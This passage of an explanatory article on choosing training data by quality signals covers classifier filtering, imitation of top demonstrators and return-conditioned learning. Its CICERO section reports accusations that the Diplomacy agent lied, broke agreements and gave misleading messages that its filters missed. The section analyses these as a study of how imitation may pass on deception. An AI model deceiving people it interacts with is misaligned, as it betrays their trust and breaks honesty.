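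Gao attributes the fall to Goodhart's law, which says that a measure tends to lose its value once people optimise for it. Normally distributed noise would only shrink the gains from stricter filtering, but a second experiment suggests a more systematic error. Gao measured the share of surviving pages that resembled books. It was steady until the filter discarded about 60% of pages, then dropped sharply. The share resembling medical abstracts fell even sooner. Reddit users seldom link to whole chapters of novels or to research summaries, so a strict filter removes such pages as low quality.

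Li and colleagues found the opposite trend over a narrower range. With their instruction and ELI5 references, keeping the top 10% of pages gave a score of 41.0, compared with 39.8 for the top 15% and 38.7 for the top 20%. The two results are compatible because how strict a filter should be depends on how closely its score matches what the developer wants. A threshold that suits one classifier may be far too strict for another.

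### Expert judgement and prestigious sources

Careful judgement by experts might be a better guide if popularity is too noisy. An appendix to *DataComp-LM* tests this idea. The team asked 16 AI graduate students and professors to mark 499 random web documents as good or bad for training a language model. The annotators could look through the tasks the models would face. Three people judged each document, and pairs of annotators agreed 71% of the time on average.

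The team then measured how well various filters agreed with the annotators' majority judgement, using the probability that a filter ranks a random good document above a random bad one. Random ranking would give 50%. A filter that used a language model to judge whether each document was suitable reached about 82%, but the model trained on the documents it selected scored about 28.5. Several fastText filters led to scores above 31. The fastText filters that produced the best and worst models agreed with the annotators equally well, at about 73%. Across all the filters, agreement with human judgement didn't predict how good the trained model would be.

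This is a small sample of documents, and experts who disagree so often may be poor judges of an unfamiliar question. Another explanation, from Li and colleagues, is that people may choose documents that are each good but too similar to one another. People judge one page at a time, but a model learns from the whole collection, so a hundred excellent introductions to the same subject may teach it less than a mixture that includes some awkward pages on other subjects. Votes have the same limitation, because voters don't know what else is in the corpus.

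Reputable sources had mixed effects too. The team replaced a third of several web datasets with text from sources such as Wikipedia, books, Stack Exchange and GitHub. This raised the score of a model trained on C4 from 23.7 to 25.9, but lowered the score for their best classifier-filtered dataset from 31.1 to 29.9. The reputable sources were better than average web text but worse than the web text the classifier had selected.

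### What quality classifiers reward

The usual explanation for the success of quality classifiers is that they find pages similar to the reference texts. Nait Saada, Bethune and colleagues (2026), in *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold*, show that this is only partly true. Suppose a classifier trains on equal numbers of reference texts and web pages. For a document x, let r(x) be its probability in the reference set divided by its probability on the web. An ideal classifier gives it the score

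s(x) = r(x) / (r(x) + 1)

A page therefore ranks highly only if it is much more typical of the reference set than of the web.

A made-up example shows the consequences. Suppose the web contains three kinds of page, in the proportions below.

| Kind of page | Share of the web | Share of the reference set | Ratio r | Classifier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spam | 50% | 5% | 0.1 | 0.09 |
| Ordinary articles | 49% | 75% | 1.5 | 0.60 |
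| Step-by-step explanations | 1% | 20% | 20 | 0.95 |

Keeping the top 50% of pages removes all the spam and leaves the other pages in the proportions they had on the web, 98% ordinary articles and 2% explanations. Keeping the top 1% leaves only explanations. Neither setting reproduces the reference set. The looser filter mostly removes bad pages, while the stricter one narrows the data to whatever most distinguishes the reference set from the web.

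Nait Saada and colleagues found this pattern when they trained 350-million-parameter models on a large web corpus with five reference sets. Stricter filtering generally improved accuracy on school science questions, but eventually reduced it when the references were mathematical web pages. For every reference set except the science questions themselves, the models got better and then worse at predicting the reference texts as filtering became stricter. With two of the sets, models trained with the strictest filters predicted the reference texts worse than a model trained with no filter. In the example above, a model trained only on explanations would likewise be bad at predicting the ordinary articles that make up most of the reference set.

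They also compared the classifier with importance sampling, which chooses web pages to match the reference set as closely as possible. When the reference set was instruction data, models trained on pages chosen by importance sampling predicted the reference texts better, but models trained on pages chosen by the classifier did better on the science questions. The classifier had in effect filtered the reference set too, by ignoring the parts that looked like ordinary web text.

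The team also tested whether developers would do better to train directly on reference-quality text if they had enough of it. To get enough text, they used the instruction data to select the best 20% of the web corpus as a new reference set. A model trained directly on this set reached 50.1% accuracy, while a model trained on the 1% of web pages that a second classifier judged most typical of the set reached 53.8%. Because the new reference set consisted of filtered web pages, the result doesn't show that filtering would beat an unlimited supply of the original instruction data.

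When a developer uses upvoted answers as references for choosing web pages, the resulting corpus contains pages with whatever features separate those answers from the rest of the web, which may not be the features the voters liked. These features may include explanations and correct grammar, but also style or subject.

In *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?*, Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz (2026) measured how style affects three classifiers that score pages from 0 to 5 for educational value. The classifiers learned from ratings by large language models, not from public votes. The researchers had a language model rewrite each of 100,000 web documents in the style of Wikipedia, with instructions to preserve the information and change only the presentation.

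The average scores rose from about 1.2 to between 1.5 and 1.6, and one classifier showed a rise in all 26 subject areas checked. Depending on the classifier, 5% to 7% of the documents failed the usual threshold of 3 in their original form but passed after rewriting. In a separate check, human annotators scored 100 documents an average of 0.77 points lower than a language model did using the same instructions. The researchers had picked documents whose scores changed most after rewriting, so the gap may be larger than for typical pages.

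Some of the rewritten pages may have been easier to learn from, but the researchers didn't train a model to find out. The result still shows that the same information can pass or fail depending on how it is written. Someone who wants to get text into training corpora could exploit this, much as owners of malicious repositories exploit fake stars, and rewriting a page may be easier than faking popularity.

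### When unfiltered text wins

The experiments so far compare datasets at a fixed amount of training, usually with far more raw text available than the model could use. When text is that plentiful, a discarded page can be replaced with another. The choice is harder when good text is scarce, because a developer must either train many times on the pages that pass the filter or include pages that fail it.

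Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026), in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, studied that case. They took a random sample of about 670 million tokens from Common Crawl and made five filtered versions of it. Three each applied a single rule, such as keeping only English pages. The fourth combined the usual rules against spam and repetition and kept 13% of the text. The fifth added deduplication and the classifier based on instruction data and ELI5 answers, which left 2.1%. They trained models of several sizes on each version until more training stopped helping or they reached the limit of their computing budget.

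Small models did better with filtering. For models with 330 million parameters or more, the unfiltered pool eventually gave better results than all five filtered versions, and larger models needed less training to reach that point. The strictest version had only about 14 million tokens, which could have put it at a disadvantage, but the unfiltered pool also did better than 100 million tokens of text filtered in the same way.

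They judged the models mainly by how well they predicted text from three other datasets. Two of these were filtered web corpora and the third was synthetic educational text, so this test doesn't obviously favour models trained on unfiltered data. Results on question-answering tests were noisier but showed roughly the same trend.

The team added documents with their words in random order to see how bad a page could be and still help. Small models got worse. The 330-million-parameter model eventually did better with the scrambled documents than without them, except when they outnumbered the real ones eight to one, and the researchers expected it to benefit even then with longer training. A scrambled sentence about the capital of France still places "France" near "Paris", which a large enough model can use. The researchers suggest that a large model can learn from bad pages without them interfering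 with what it has learned from good ones, while a small model has to split its limited capacity between the two.

These experiments used pools of 670 million to 10 billion tokens, which are very small compared with the 240 trillion in the full collection the team sampled from. With larger pools, models also needed disproportionately more training before unfiltered text gave better results than filtered text. A model with one billion parameters needed about one pass through the smallest pool, three through a pool of 2 billion tokens and ten through the largest.

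Mohri and colleagues extrapolated this trend to the full collection, which is 24,000 times larger than any pool they tested. They estimated that unfiltered text would overtake text filtered by the usual rules at about 10³⁰ FLOP, the number of arithmetic operations used in training. That is around 2,000 times their estimate for the largest current training runs, and ten times a forecast they cite for 2030. The extrapolation doesn't cover when unfiltered text would overtake the classifier-filtered version. The researchers expect filtering to remain important wherever computing power is the main constraint. They also note that their small samples contain fewer duplicates than the full crawl, and that they didn't test what happens when a model trained on unfiltered text is trained further to become an assistant.

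They do make an exception for text that gives wrong answers. If enough pages name Copenhagen as the capital of France, a bigger model will learn that more reliably. In an appendix, they give a simple condition for when a filter helps with such errors. Among the training examples relevant to a question, let P be the share that give the right answer. Let R be the rate at which wrong examples pass the filter divided by the rate at which right ones do. After filtering, the share of right answers is

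P / (P + (1 − P)R)

Filtering pages by popularity improves accuracy only if the filter keeps a smaller fraction of wrong pages than of right ones. Suppose 90% of the relevant pages are right. If the filter keeps wrong pages at half the rate of right ones, 94.7% of the remaining pages are right. If it keeps them at twice the rate, because the false story is more entertaining, the share falls to 81.8%.

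A spot check suggests that P is already high for some subjects. The team searched Common Crawl for pages related to test questions about religion, astronomy, biology and genetics, and used a language model to sort them. In each subject, pages supporting the right answer outnumbered pages contradicting it by more than ten to one. With so few errors to remove, a filter can't improve the data much for such questions, and a very strict one may discard nearly all the pages that contain the answer. Votes could help more where false claims are common, but only if voters in that community favour true answers over false ones. The experiments with stars and PageRank measured only overall test scores, so R is still unknown for those signals.

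## What does a model pick up from the most successful demonstrators?

In games and robot work, developers can often measure what a demonstrator achieved, such as winning a match or finishing a task quickly, rather than relying on an audience's votes. Top-fraction behavioural cloning uses these results as the esteem signal. The developer records many episodes with their outcomes, ranks the episodes or the people who produced them, keeps the top fraction, and trains a model to predict the actions in it. Ranking people is usually more reliable, because luck affects an average over hundreds of games less than it affects a single result.

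Selecting demonstrators more strictly raises the standard of the demonstrations but leaves fewer of them, and they cover a narrower set of situations. A skilled robot operator seldom misaligns a part, so recordings of skilled operators may contain few examples of recovering from a misalignment. If a robot trained on them makes a small error, it can end up in a position that no recording covers, where further errors are more likely. How strict the selection should be therefore depends on how much data there is and how much the demonstrators differ in skill.

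### Strong players and skilled operators

DeepMind's AlphaGo, which plays Go, and AlphaStar, which plays the video game StarCraft II, began by imitating the games of strong human players. Brown, Dinan and colleagues explain in *Supplementary Materials for Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* (2022) that imitation helped with exploration, since a program that starts with random moves rarely finds a good strategy. DeepMind then improved both programs with reinforcement learning, so we can't tell from their final strength how much the choice of players mattered. The training method also matters. In *AlphaStar Unplugged* (2023), an agent trained only on recorded games won 90% of its matches against an earlier AlphaStar agent that DeepMind had trained by behavioural cloning.

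Robotics offers more direct tests. In *What Matters in Learning from Offline Human Demonstrations for Robot Manipulation*, Mandlekar, Xu and colleagues (2021) compared six learning algorithms on human demonstrations of varying quality and released the data. Some of their datasets combine demonstrations from operators at different skill levels, so other researchers can check whether selecting the better operators helps.

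In *CuraEval*, Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026) did this with 300 demonstrations of a simulated task called "square", in which a robot arm fits a square nut over a peg. Six operators at three skill levels produced the demonstrations. All 300 succeeded, so they could be ranked by length but not by success alone. Of the 75 shortest, 60 came from higher-skill operators and three from lower-skill ones. The table shows how often robots succeeded after the same number of training steps on each selection.

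| Demonstrations kept | Shortest | Random selection |
|---|---|---|
| 75 | 63.0% | 62.5% |
| 150 | 76.5% | 70.7% |
| 225 | 80.4% | 76.3% |
| All 300 | 79.7% | 79.7% |

Training on the shortest half of the demonstrations worked better than training on a random half, and this was the only one of the three differences that stayed statistically significant after the team corrected for the number of comparisons. Choosing the shortest quarter made almost no difference compared with choosing a quarter at random. The robot trained on the shortest quarter did about 17 percentage points worse than the one trained on all the demonstrations, even though most of that quarter came from the best operators. The slower and less skilled demonstrations evidently contained something useful.

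Short demonstrations also contain less data. The 75 shortest averaged 159 recorded steps each, compared with 269 for the whole dataset, so they matched the random selection with about 59% as many steps as a typical random set would have. This suggests that each step was more useful, but Xu and colleagues didn't test this by comparing selections with equal numbers of steps.

On this task and an easier one, no selection reliably beat training on all the data, even with several other ways of scoring demonstrations, though the results are uncertain enough that useful gains remain possible. One method, which favoured unusual movements, kept 51 lower-skill demonstrations and two higher-skill ones out of 75, and its success rate was only 41.7%. But operator skill can't be the whole explanation, because two other selections matched each other in the number of demonstrations from each skill level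 and still achieved different success rates, 47.0% and 58.0%.

An early version of the experiment made selecting demonstrations look more useful. The team tested each robot at several points in training, with 50 attempts each time, and reported the best score. By that measure, training on the 225 shortest demonstrations appeared to raise success from 76.7% to 86.7%. When the team tested the same training runs at the end, with 200 attempts and a different random seed, success was 79.5% with the selected data and 80.5% with the full data. Reporting the best of several noisy scores favours lucky ones, just as picking the top performer does.

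### Whose success counts

A demonstrator's success doesn't guarantee that a learner can repeat it. *Curating Demonstrations using Online Experience* (2025) gives the example of an operator who picks up a spoon by the edge of its head. The operator may succeed every time, while a robot that copies the movement slightly wrong drops the spoon. A clumsier-looking grip that tolerates small errors would be a better example to copy.

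Some researchers therefore use influence functions to score demonstrations by their effect on the learner. These functions estimate how a trained model would change if a particular example had been given more or less weight in training. One such method, CUPID, scores a demonstration by its estimated influence on the robot's successful attempts minus its influence on the failures. The motivation, according to *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026), is that choosing demonstrations by intuitive measures of quality sometimes led to worse robots than choosing them at random.

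Xu and colleagues tested their own version of CUPID on the square task. Training on the 225 demonstrations it selected gave 82.0% success, which was higher than training on all 300, but the difference was not reliable. When it selected only 75, it did no better than random selection. Scoring the demonstrations took about 36 hours on a graphics processor, and repeating the scoring with a different trained robot changed much of the ranking.

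Selecting data by influence score can also make the data less varied. *Quality over Quantity* (2026) reports that a naive version of this method tends to choose many near-identical moments, which leaves other situations uncovered. The paper instead adds up the scores within each demonstration and selects whole demonstrations.

### Estimating skill without being told

Often nobody has rated the demonstrators. *Imitation Learning by Estimating Expertise of Demonstrators* (2022) introduces ILEED, a method that learns the task while estimating each demonstrator's skill. Skill can vary with the situation. For example, the same driver might be good on motorways and poor at parking.

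A simplified version with K possible actions shows how this can work. Let π(a|s) be the model's current estimate of how an expert would act in situation s, and let ρ be a demonstrator's expertise there, between 0 and 1. The chance that the demonstrator takes action a is

ρ π(a|s) + (1 − ρ)/K

so a demonstrator with ρ = 1 acts like the expert and one with ρ = 0 acts at random. Training looks for the π and the levels of expertise that make the recorded actions most probable.

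Suppose the model currently predicts that an expert would choose the first of four actions with 70% probability and each of the others with 10%. If a demonstrator with ρ = 0.9 picks the second action, the probability that this was an expert choice is 0.09/(0.09 + 0.025), or 78%. For a demonstrator with ρ = 0.3, it is 15%. These probabilities can serve as weights in the next round of training, so the model learns more from the unusual choice when the skilled demonstrator makes it. The training procedure then updates each ρ to reflect how often that person's actions looked expert, and repeats the process.

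ILEED outperformed ordinary imitation, and its estimates of demonstrators' skill were accurate in tests where the true levels were known. Its developers had not yet checked whether the estimates are accurate when skill varies by situation. They also note that the method treats poor performance as random noise. If most demonstrators share the same bad habit, the habit looks like expertise because it is consistent, and the method could give a low rating to the one person who does the task properly.

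*Robot Data Curation with Mutual Information Estimators* (2025) ranks demonstrations by a different kind of consistency. Its measure is the mutual information between situations S and actions A,

I(S; A) = H(A) − H(A|S)

where H(A) measures how varied the actions are overall and H(A|S) how unpredictable they are once the situation is known. A demonstration scores well if it contributes varied actions that the situation explains. This ranking measured quality better than several earlier methods did. It doesn't measure success, however, and the researchers assume that every demonstration completes the task. They also warn that a robot that pauses for a long time in one position behaves very predictably there without doing anything useful.

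### Outplaying every demonstrator

A model can sometimes outperform everyone it imitates, so selecting elite demonstrators matters less than it would if their skill were an upper limit. In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained a model to predict moves in chess games, and it sometimes played better than every player in its training data. They call this transcendence and attribute it to low-temperature sampling.

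Temperature, τ, is a setting that a developer chooses when using a trained model. If the model has learned to give move a the probability p(a), it plays the move with a probability proportional to

p(a)^(1/τ)

At a sampling temperature (τ) of 1, the model plays each move with the probability it assigns to that move. Lower temperatures favour the most probable move, and near zero the model almost always plays it.

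Suppose the players in a dataset find the best move in some position 40% of the time, and their other choices are spread evenly over six worse moves. The strongest player finds the best move 60% of the time. At τ = 1, an ideal imitator finds it 40% of the time, like the players as a group. At τ = 0.5 it does so 73% of the time, more often than the strongest player, and as τ approaches zero the rate approaches 100%. Lowering τ works like a majority vote, and it helps here because the players make different mistakes, so no single mistake is as common as the best move.

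Lowering the temperature makes the model repeat a mistake more often if most players make it. If 55% of the players fall for the same trap and 45% avoid it, the model avoids it only 40% of the time at τ = 0.5, and almost never as τ approaches zero. Low-temperature sampling is conformist in the strict sense used by Morgan and colleagues, because the model makes the majority's choice more often than the players do.

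*A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (2025) calls this first route "skill denoising" and describes two others. In "skill selection", demonstrators have different specialities and mostly contribute within them, so a model can learn openings from one player and endgames from another. In "skill generalization", the model combines knowledge from several people in a way that none of them did, which requires data with varied phrasing and examples of such combinations. The paper's experiments are small and controlled, and its classification doesn't cover the discovery of skills that no demonstrator had.

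These results weaken the case for training only on elite demonstrators when ordinary ones make unrelated mistakes. A model may then learn more from a large group of average players than from a few champions. The case is stronger when only the elite know something useful. Suppose 2% of players know a winning move and the rest always play an ordinary one. If a model is trained on all of them, lowering its temperature makes the winning move even rarer. Training only on the 2% would make the winning move the model's usual choice, provided the developer can identify those players.

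### When the top performers are not the best

The people with the very best results are not always the most skilled. Denrell and Liu (2012), in *Top performers are not the most impressive when extreme performance indicates unreliability*, modelled settings where early success makes later success more likely, and this effect is stronger for some people than for others. They found that the highest performers may be less skilled on average than those just below them. Denrell explains on his website that an extreme result is evidence of a strong rich-get-richer process more than of exceptional skill.

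This goes further than ordinary regression to the mean, where the top performers are still the most skilled on average. A small example shows how the order can reverse. Suppose many people each play ten rounds of a game. Half are skilled and win 60% of rounds on average, while the rest win 40%. In each group, half the players have independent rounds. The other half are streaky. After their first round, each round has a 90% chance of repeating the previous result and a 10% chance of being decided afresh by skill.

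| Rounds won out of 10 | Share who are skilled | Share who are streaky |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 78% | 37% |
| 9 | 70% | 65% |
| 10 | 65% | 99% |

Almost everyone with a perfect record is streaky, and many have that record because they won the first round. They are still more likely to be skilled than the average player, but a developer who wants skilled demonstrators would do better to choose people with eight wins. Exponential weighting would instead favor people with perfect records the most.

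It is uncertain whether the highest earners fit this pattern. Keuschnigg, van de Rijt and Bol (2023), in *The plateauing of cognitive ability among top earners*, compared the wages of 59,000 Swedish men with their scores on a compulsory military test. Cognitive ability rose with wages up to about €60,000 a year, then levelled off at roughly one standard deviation above average. The top 1% of earners scored slightly lower than the group just below. But *Notes on the shape of the ability earnings relation* finds that the relationship gets steeper near the top, across several ways of measuring it. A general test also doesn't measure many of the skills people use at work, so we can't tell directly from either result whom to imitate.

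Repeated selection can eventually lower the average skill of those who survive it, even without a rich-get-richer process. Denrell, Liu and Le Mens show in *When More Selection is Worse* that this average can rise at first and later fall when performance is just skill plus noise.

The risk for developers depends on how the demonstrators became successful. Every chess game starts from the same position, and a rating combines many games, so the highest-rated players are probably among the most skilled. Choosing demonstrators by follower count, sales or company growth is riskier, because early success brings attention or money that helps produce more success.

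### CICERO and the habits of good players

Winners may also have habits that a developer doesn't want to pass on. One example is CICERO, a system Meta built to play the board game Diplomacy. The game's seven players compete for territory, negotiate in private and then reveal their moves simultaneously, and none of their agreements are binding. According to *Should I Trust You?* (2025), deception plays a crucial role in winning. If so, a model that imitates strong players might learn to deceive.

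In *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy*, Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues (2022) trained CICERO's dialogue model on 12.9 million messages from 40,408 online games. They kept messages from weaker players and conditioned the model on skill. Each training example included the sender's rating on a scale from 1 to 5, where 5 meant roughly the top 20%. During play, the team set the rating to 5 "so that it imitates better players". Their main comparison of dialogue models varied other inputs, so it doesn't show how much the rating helped.

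A separate planning system, trained partly by reinforcement learning, chose the moves. To connect messages to plans, the team trained a model to label each human message with the moves it seemed to propose. They didn't use the moves that followed as labels, because people sometimes lied. They also left out the 5% of turns that looked most deceptive, which they found by estimating how likely the next turn was to begin with a complaint such as "you lied to me last turn".

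The planner supplied the moves CICERO planned to make, and the dialogue model wrote a message to match. A filter then rejected messages that didn't fit the plan, though it caught only 65% of them in a test. The planner also revised its plan after every message, so CICERO could make a promise that matched its plan and later break it. Another filter blocked messages that would hurt CICERO's position, for example by revealing an attack to the victim. The team was therefore trying to prevent false statements about CICERO's plans without requiring it to disclose those plans.

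CICERO played 40 online games against 82 people, who didn't know they were playing against an AI. It scored 25.8% on average, compared with 12.4% for its opponents. Bakhtin and colleagues described it as "largely honest and helpful to its speaking partners", but acknowledged that its messages occasionally contradicted its plans.

*AI Deception* (2023) disputes this description, using examples from CICERO's games that the original paper hadn't reported. It accuses CICERO of premeditated deception, broken agreements and outright lies. In one case, CICERO made a commitment that it allegedly never intended to keep. In another, it claimed to have a girlfriend.

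The disagreement is partly about what counts as deception. *More Victories, Less Cooperation* (2024) points out that a broken commitment need not be a lie, and that some top players deceive others without ever saying anything untrue. It also notes that nobody had measured CICERO's ability to deceive or persuade, and tries to measure this by comparing players' messages with the moves they had planned and then made. The examples in *AI Deception* show that the safeguards failed to prevent false and misleading messages, but not how often this happened or whether CICERO deceived people more than a human player would.

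They are even weaker evidence that CICERO learned dishonesty from winners. Setting the rating to 5 would increase deception only if strong players deceived others more than weak players did in similar situations. Testing this would require running the same system with the rating set to 1 and to 5 and comparing the number of broken commitments. The planner is another possible cause, since it could abandon an agreement whenever a different move looked better. The remark about a girlfriend probably came from imitating ordinary chat, and the controls on CICERO's plans covered only moves in the game.

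The evidence is clearer that CICERO picked up an unwanted habit, unrelated to winning, from its demonstrators as a whole. In the training messages, 75% of the pronouns that the team counted were masculine and 1% were feminine, and CICERO tended to overuse "he" and "him" when referring to other players.

Even if a higher rating did lead to more broken promises, researchers could not easily draw conclusions about the model's values. Diplomacy players expect some deception, and a model could learn that strong players bluff in this game without becoming more likely to mislead someone who asks it for medical advice. Researchers would have to test the model outside the game to find out.

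## What happens when a model is shown the scores and asked for a high one?

A developer who filters demonstrations has to choose a quality cutoff before training. Return-conditioned imitation postpones that choice. The developer trains on every episode, labeled with its return (total reward), and asks for a high return when using the model. By Bayes' rule, an ideal model asked for a particular return acts as if it had trained only on the episodes that achieved it. Real models have limited data, though, and the low-scoring episodes affect what they learn.

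### From score to request

Reinforcement learning usually trains a system to predict rewards and choose its actions accordingly. Schmidhuber (2019), in *Reinforcement Learning Upside Down*, proposed making the reward an input instead, as part of a command to collect a certain amount of reward within a certain time. The system learns to treat its past actions between any two moments as the correct response to a command for the reward it earned in that period, within the same length of time. Each starting point pairs with every later end point, so a record of 1,000 steps yields about half a million commands. The system then tries more ambitious commands, adds the results to its training data and repeats. *Training Agents using Upside-Down Reinforcement Learning* (Srivastava, Shyam and colleagues, 2019) reported the first experiments.

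Chen, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Decision Transformer*, applied the idea to fixed datasets, using the same kind of neural network as language models. Their method has four steps:

1. At each step of a recorded episode, add up the rewards from there to the end. This sum is the return-to-go. If three steps pay 0, 2 and 3, their labels are 5, 5 and 3.
2. Write the episode as a sequence in which each step consists of its return-to-go, the situation and the action.
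3. Train the network to predict each action from everything before it in the sequence.
4. When using the model, enter the desired return as the first label. After each action, subtract the reward received, so that the label always equals the amount still to earn.

The model trains on every level of performance in the data, so it can reproduce weak play as well as strong play. On every task that Chen and colleagues checked, models asked for higher scores tended to score higher. In the video game Pong and two simulated walking tasks, the models' scores almost exactly matched the scores requested.

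### Comparison with copying only the best episodes

Chen and colleagues also trained models by behavioural cloning on only the highest-return part of the data. The first row of the table is an average over eight datasets from simulated robots, where 100 is an expert program's score. The other rows are for Atari video games, where 100 is a professional player's score.

| Task | Decision Transformer | Cloning the top 10% | Cloning the top 25% | Cloning everything |
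|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated robots | 56.1 | 56.7 | 52.7 | 39.5 |
| Breakout | 267.5 | 28.5 | 73.5 | 138.9 |
| Qbert | 15.4 | 6.6 | 16.0 | 17.3 |
| Pong | 106.1 | 2.5 | 13.3 | 85.2 |
| Seaquest | 2.5 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 2.1 |

For the robots, where data were plentiful, requesting a high return did about as well as cloning the best tenth. The Atari models trained on only 1% of the available records, or 500,000 steps, and both filters did worse than cloning everything in all four games. Decision Transformer used all 500,000 steps and beat cloning everything in three of the games. The two models had the same network and settings, so the difference comes from the return labels. But the scores are noisy, and the Breakout result varied by about 97 points across three training runs.

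In *Should We Ever Prefer Decision Transformer for Offline Reinforcement Learning?*, Omori, Dong and Ross (2025) question whether the labels are worth using. They trained a simpler network, with about half as many parameters as Decision Transformer, on only the top 10% of episodes, a cutoff they set in advance. On nine robot datasets where the whole reward came at the end of the episode, the filtered models averaged 78.2 and Decision Transformer 75.4. The filtered models scored higher on seven of the nine, but the gap between the averages is less than half the typical variation between runs. Decision Transformer also took about three times as long to train.

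For tasks where an episode either succeeds or fails, Omori and colleagues' explanation is that the label only marks which episodes were good, and the filter has already used that information. But when they trained Decision Transformer on the filtered robot-walking data alone, its average score fell to 72.9, which suggests that it had learned something from the weaker episodes.

Brandfonbrener, Bietti and colleagues (2022), in *When does return-conditioned supervised learning work for offline reinforcement learning?*, describe the general trade-off between filtering and return conditioning. A model trained on a filtered tenth of the episodes has less data to learn from, while a return-conditioned model uses all of them but has a harder task, because it must predict what people do at every level of return. Brandfonbrener and colleagues expect conditioning to work better when poor episodes still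 show how the environment works, as when a clumsy Breakout player's games show how the ball bounces.

### When a high score came from luck

Suppose demonstrators choose between a safe action that always pays 5 and a gamble that pays 10 one time in ten and otherwise nothing. They choose each half the time, so they earn 3 on average. The table shows what an ideal return-conditioned model does when someone asks for each of the three possible payoffs.

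| Requested payoff | Share of episodes with that payoff | What the model does | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5% | Always gambles | 1 |
| 5 | 50% | Always plays safe | 5 |
| 0 | 45% | Always gambles | 1 |

Every episode that scored 10 was a gamble, so a model asked for 10 always gambles. It scores 1 on average, a third of what the demonstrators scored, and behaves exactly like a model asked for 0. More data wouldn't help, because the model has correctly learned what people did before they scored 10. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) explains that asking for a high return favours actions with a good best case over actions with a good average.

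A filter has the same weakness. The top 5% of episodes are all winning gambles, so a model that cloned them would gamble every time. Keeping the top 55% would add all the safe episodes, and the model would then gamble only one time in eleven and earn about 4.6.

Brandfonbrener and colleagues worked out when return conditioning is reliable. Their result requires the request to fall by the reward received at each step, as it does in Decision Transformer. With rewards between 0 and 1, the model's average return then falls short of the request by at most

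ε(1/α + 2)H²

where H is the number of steps in an episode, α is the probability that the demonstrators reach the requested return, and ε is the largest chance that an action has something other than its usual effect. If nothing depends on chance, ε is zero and the model achieves what the user asks for, provided that the return occurs in the data. Asking for the best possible return then gives the best possible behaviour.

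In the gamble, ε is 0.1 and α is 0.05, so the theorem's limit on the shortfall is 2.2. This limit is uninformative because no payoff on this scale exceeds 1. The model's actual shortfall is 0.9. The formula also shows that requesting rare returns is risky, because a small α magnifies the effect of even a little randomness.

A more modest request solves the problem here, but Brandfonbrener and colleagues give an example where no request works. Suppose one action succeeds 99% of the time and another 1% of the time, and demonstrators choose the good action only 1% of the time. Then half of all successes come from the bad action, because demonstrators chose it so often. A model asked for success therefore chooses the good action half the time and succeeds only 50% of the time.

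Paster, McIlraith and Ba (2022), in *You Can't Count on Luck*, propose labelling each episode with the average return of similar behaviour. In the gamble, all risky episodes would get the label 1 and all safe ones the label 5, so a model asked for 5, now the highest label, would play safe. Their method, ESPER, uses two networks to find groups of similar episodes. One assigns episodes to groups, and the other predicts what happens next from the situation, the action and the group. The first is trained to make the groups useful for predicting the demonstrator's actions but useless for predicting the environment's response. A group of lucky winners would fail this second requirement, because knowing an episode was in it would reveal how the gamble turned out.

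Paster and colleagues tested ESPER on three tasks in which the best possible average is 1. In a gambling task, ESPER averaged 1.0 and Decision Transformer averaged −0.02. In a simplified version of the puzzle game 2048, ESPER scored 0.81 and Decision Transformer scored 0.57. Training the return-conditioned model on twenty times as much 2048 data did not improve it. ESPER scored 0.99 in Connect Four against an opponent with a random weakness, but the paper gives conflicting figures for Decision Transformer on that game. ESPER needs a good model of how the environment responds, and its results can vary with the training settings and the groups it finds.

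Russo (2026), in *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement*, proved a result that at first seems to contradict the gamble. If episodes either succeed or fail, a model that exactly imitates the successful ones never succeeds less often than the demonstrators. For a single decision, let Q(a) be the success rate after action a and V the demonstrators' overall success rate. Asking for success gives each action a relative weight of Q(a)/V, and the model's success rate rises by a fraction

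Var(Q)/V²

This is the covariance formula for selection, with success as both the weight and the trait. The covariance of a quantity with itself is its variance, which can't be negative. Russo shows that in longer tasks the improvement in each situation is at least this large.

The theorem holds for the gamble if success means receiving 10. Q is 0.1 for the gamble and 0 for the safe action, V is 0.05, and the formula gives an improvement of 100%. The model receives 10 in 10% of episodes, twice the demonstrators' 5%. Its average payoff falls because receiving 10 was a poor definition of success. Russo warns that setting a threshold on returns can increase the measured improvement while worsening performance on the real objective.

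A developer who cares about average payoff could instead mark each episode as a success with a probability proportional to its payoff, such as 50% for a payoff of 5 and 100% for a payoff of 10. A model asked for success would then play safe five times out of six and earn 4.3 on average. This beats the demonstrators' average of 3 but falls short of the best possible average, as is typical of the method. In one of Russo's examples, two actions succeed 49.5% and 50.5% of the time, and conditioning on success raises the overall success rate from 50% to 50.005%.

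Chance matters less within a piece of text, since adding a word has only one possible result, but it can still affect the score. Suppose a forum gives cautious forecasts five votes, and bold ones ten if they come true and none otherwise. If bold forecasts come true one time in ten, they average only one vote. A model asked for posts with ten votes would still write only bold forecasts, and nine in ten would be wrong.

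### Combining parts of different episodes

Return conditioning can also fail to combine the best parts of different episodes, even when nothing depends on chance. Suppose two recorded episodes pass through the same halfway point. The first earns 7 before it and 2 after, and the second earns 2 before it and 6 after. The first half of the first episode followed by the second half of the second would earn 13. A model asked for 9, the best recorded total, earns 7 in the first half, which leaves a target of 2, so it copies the second half that earned 2.

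In *How to Provably Improve Return Conditioned Supervised Learning?*, Liu, Yang and colleagues (2025) request, at every step, the highest return that any recorded episode went on to earn from the current situation, without subtracting the rewards already received. In the example, the request is 9 at the start and 6 at the halfway point, and the model earns 13. They prove that this never does worse than subtracting the rewards, and they report better results than Decision Transformer on standard robot tasks. In the gamble, the request would still be 10 under the simplest form of their rule, which they analyse for environments without chance.

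Methods based on dynamic programming, which estimate the value of each action separately, can combine episodes without this change. In one experiment, Brandfonbrener and colleagues rewarded a moving point for reaching a central goal and penalised it for entering a ring around the goal. The recorded paths were random walks that drifted towards one corner. Any walk that reached the goal had probably spent longer in the ring than at the goal, so hardly any had a positive total, and the return-conditioned models never achieved one. The models did well when the reward instead rose gradually towards the goal.

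Dynamic programming did better than return conditioning on most of the standard datasets that Brandfonbrener and colleagues tried. Decision Transformer, a return-conditioned method, did best on a set of 25 human demonstrations of manipulating a pen, which were good but covered few situations.

### Asking for more than anyone achieved

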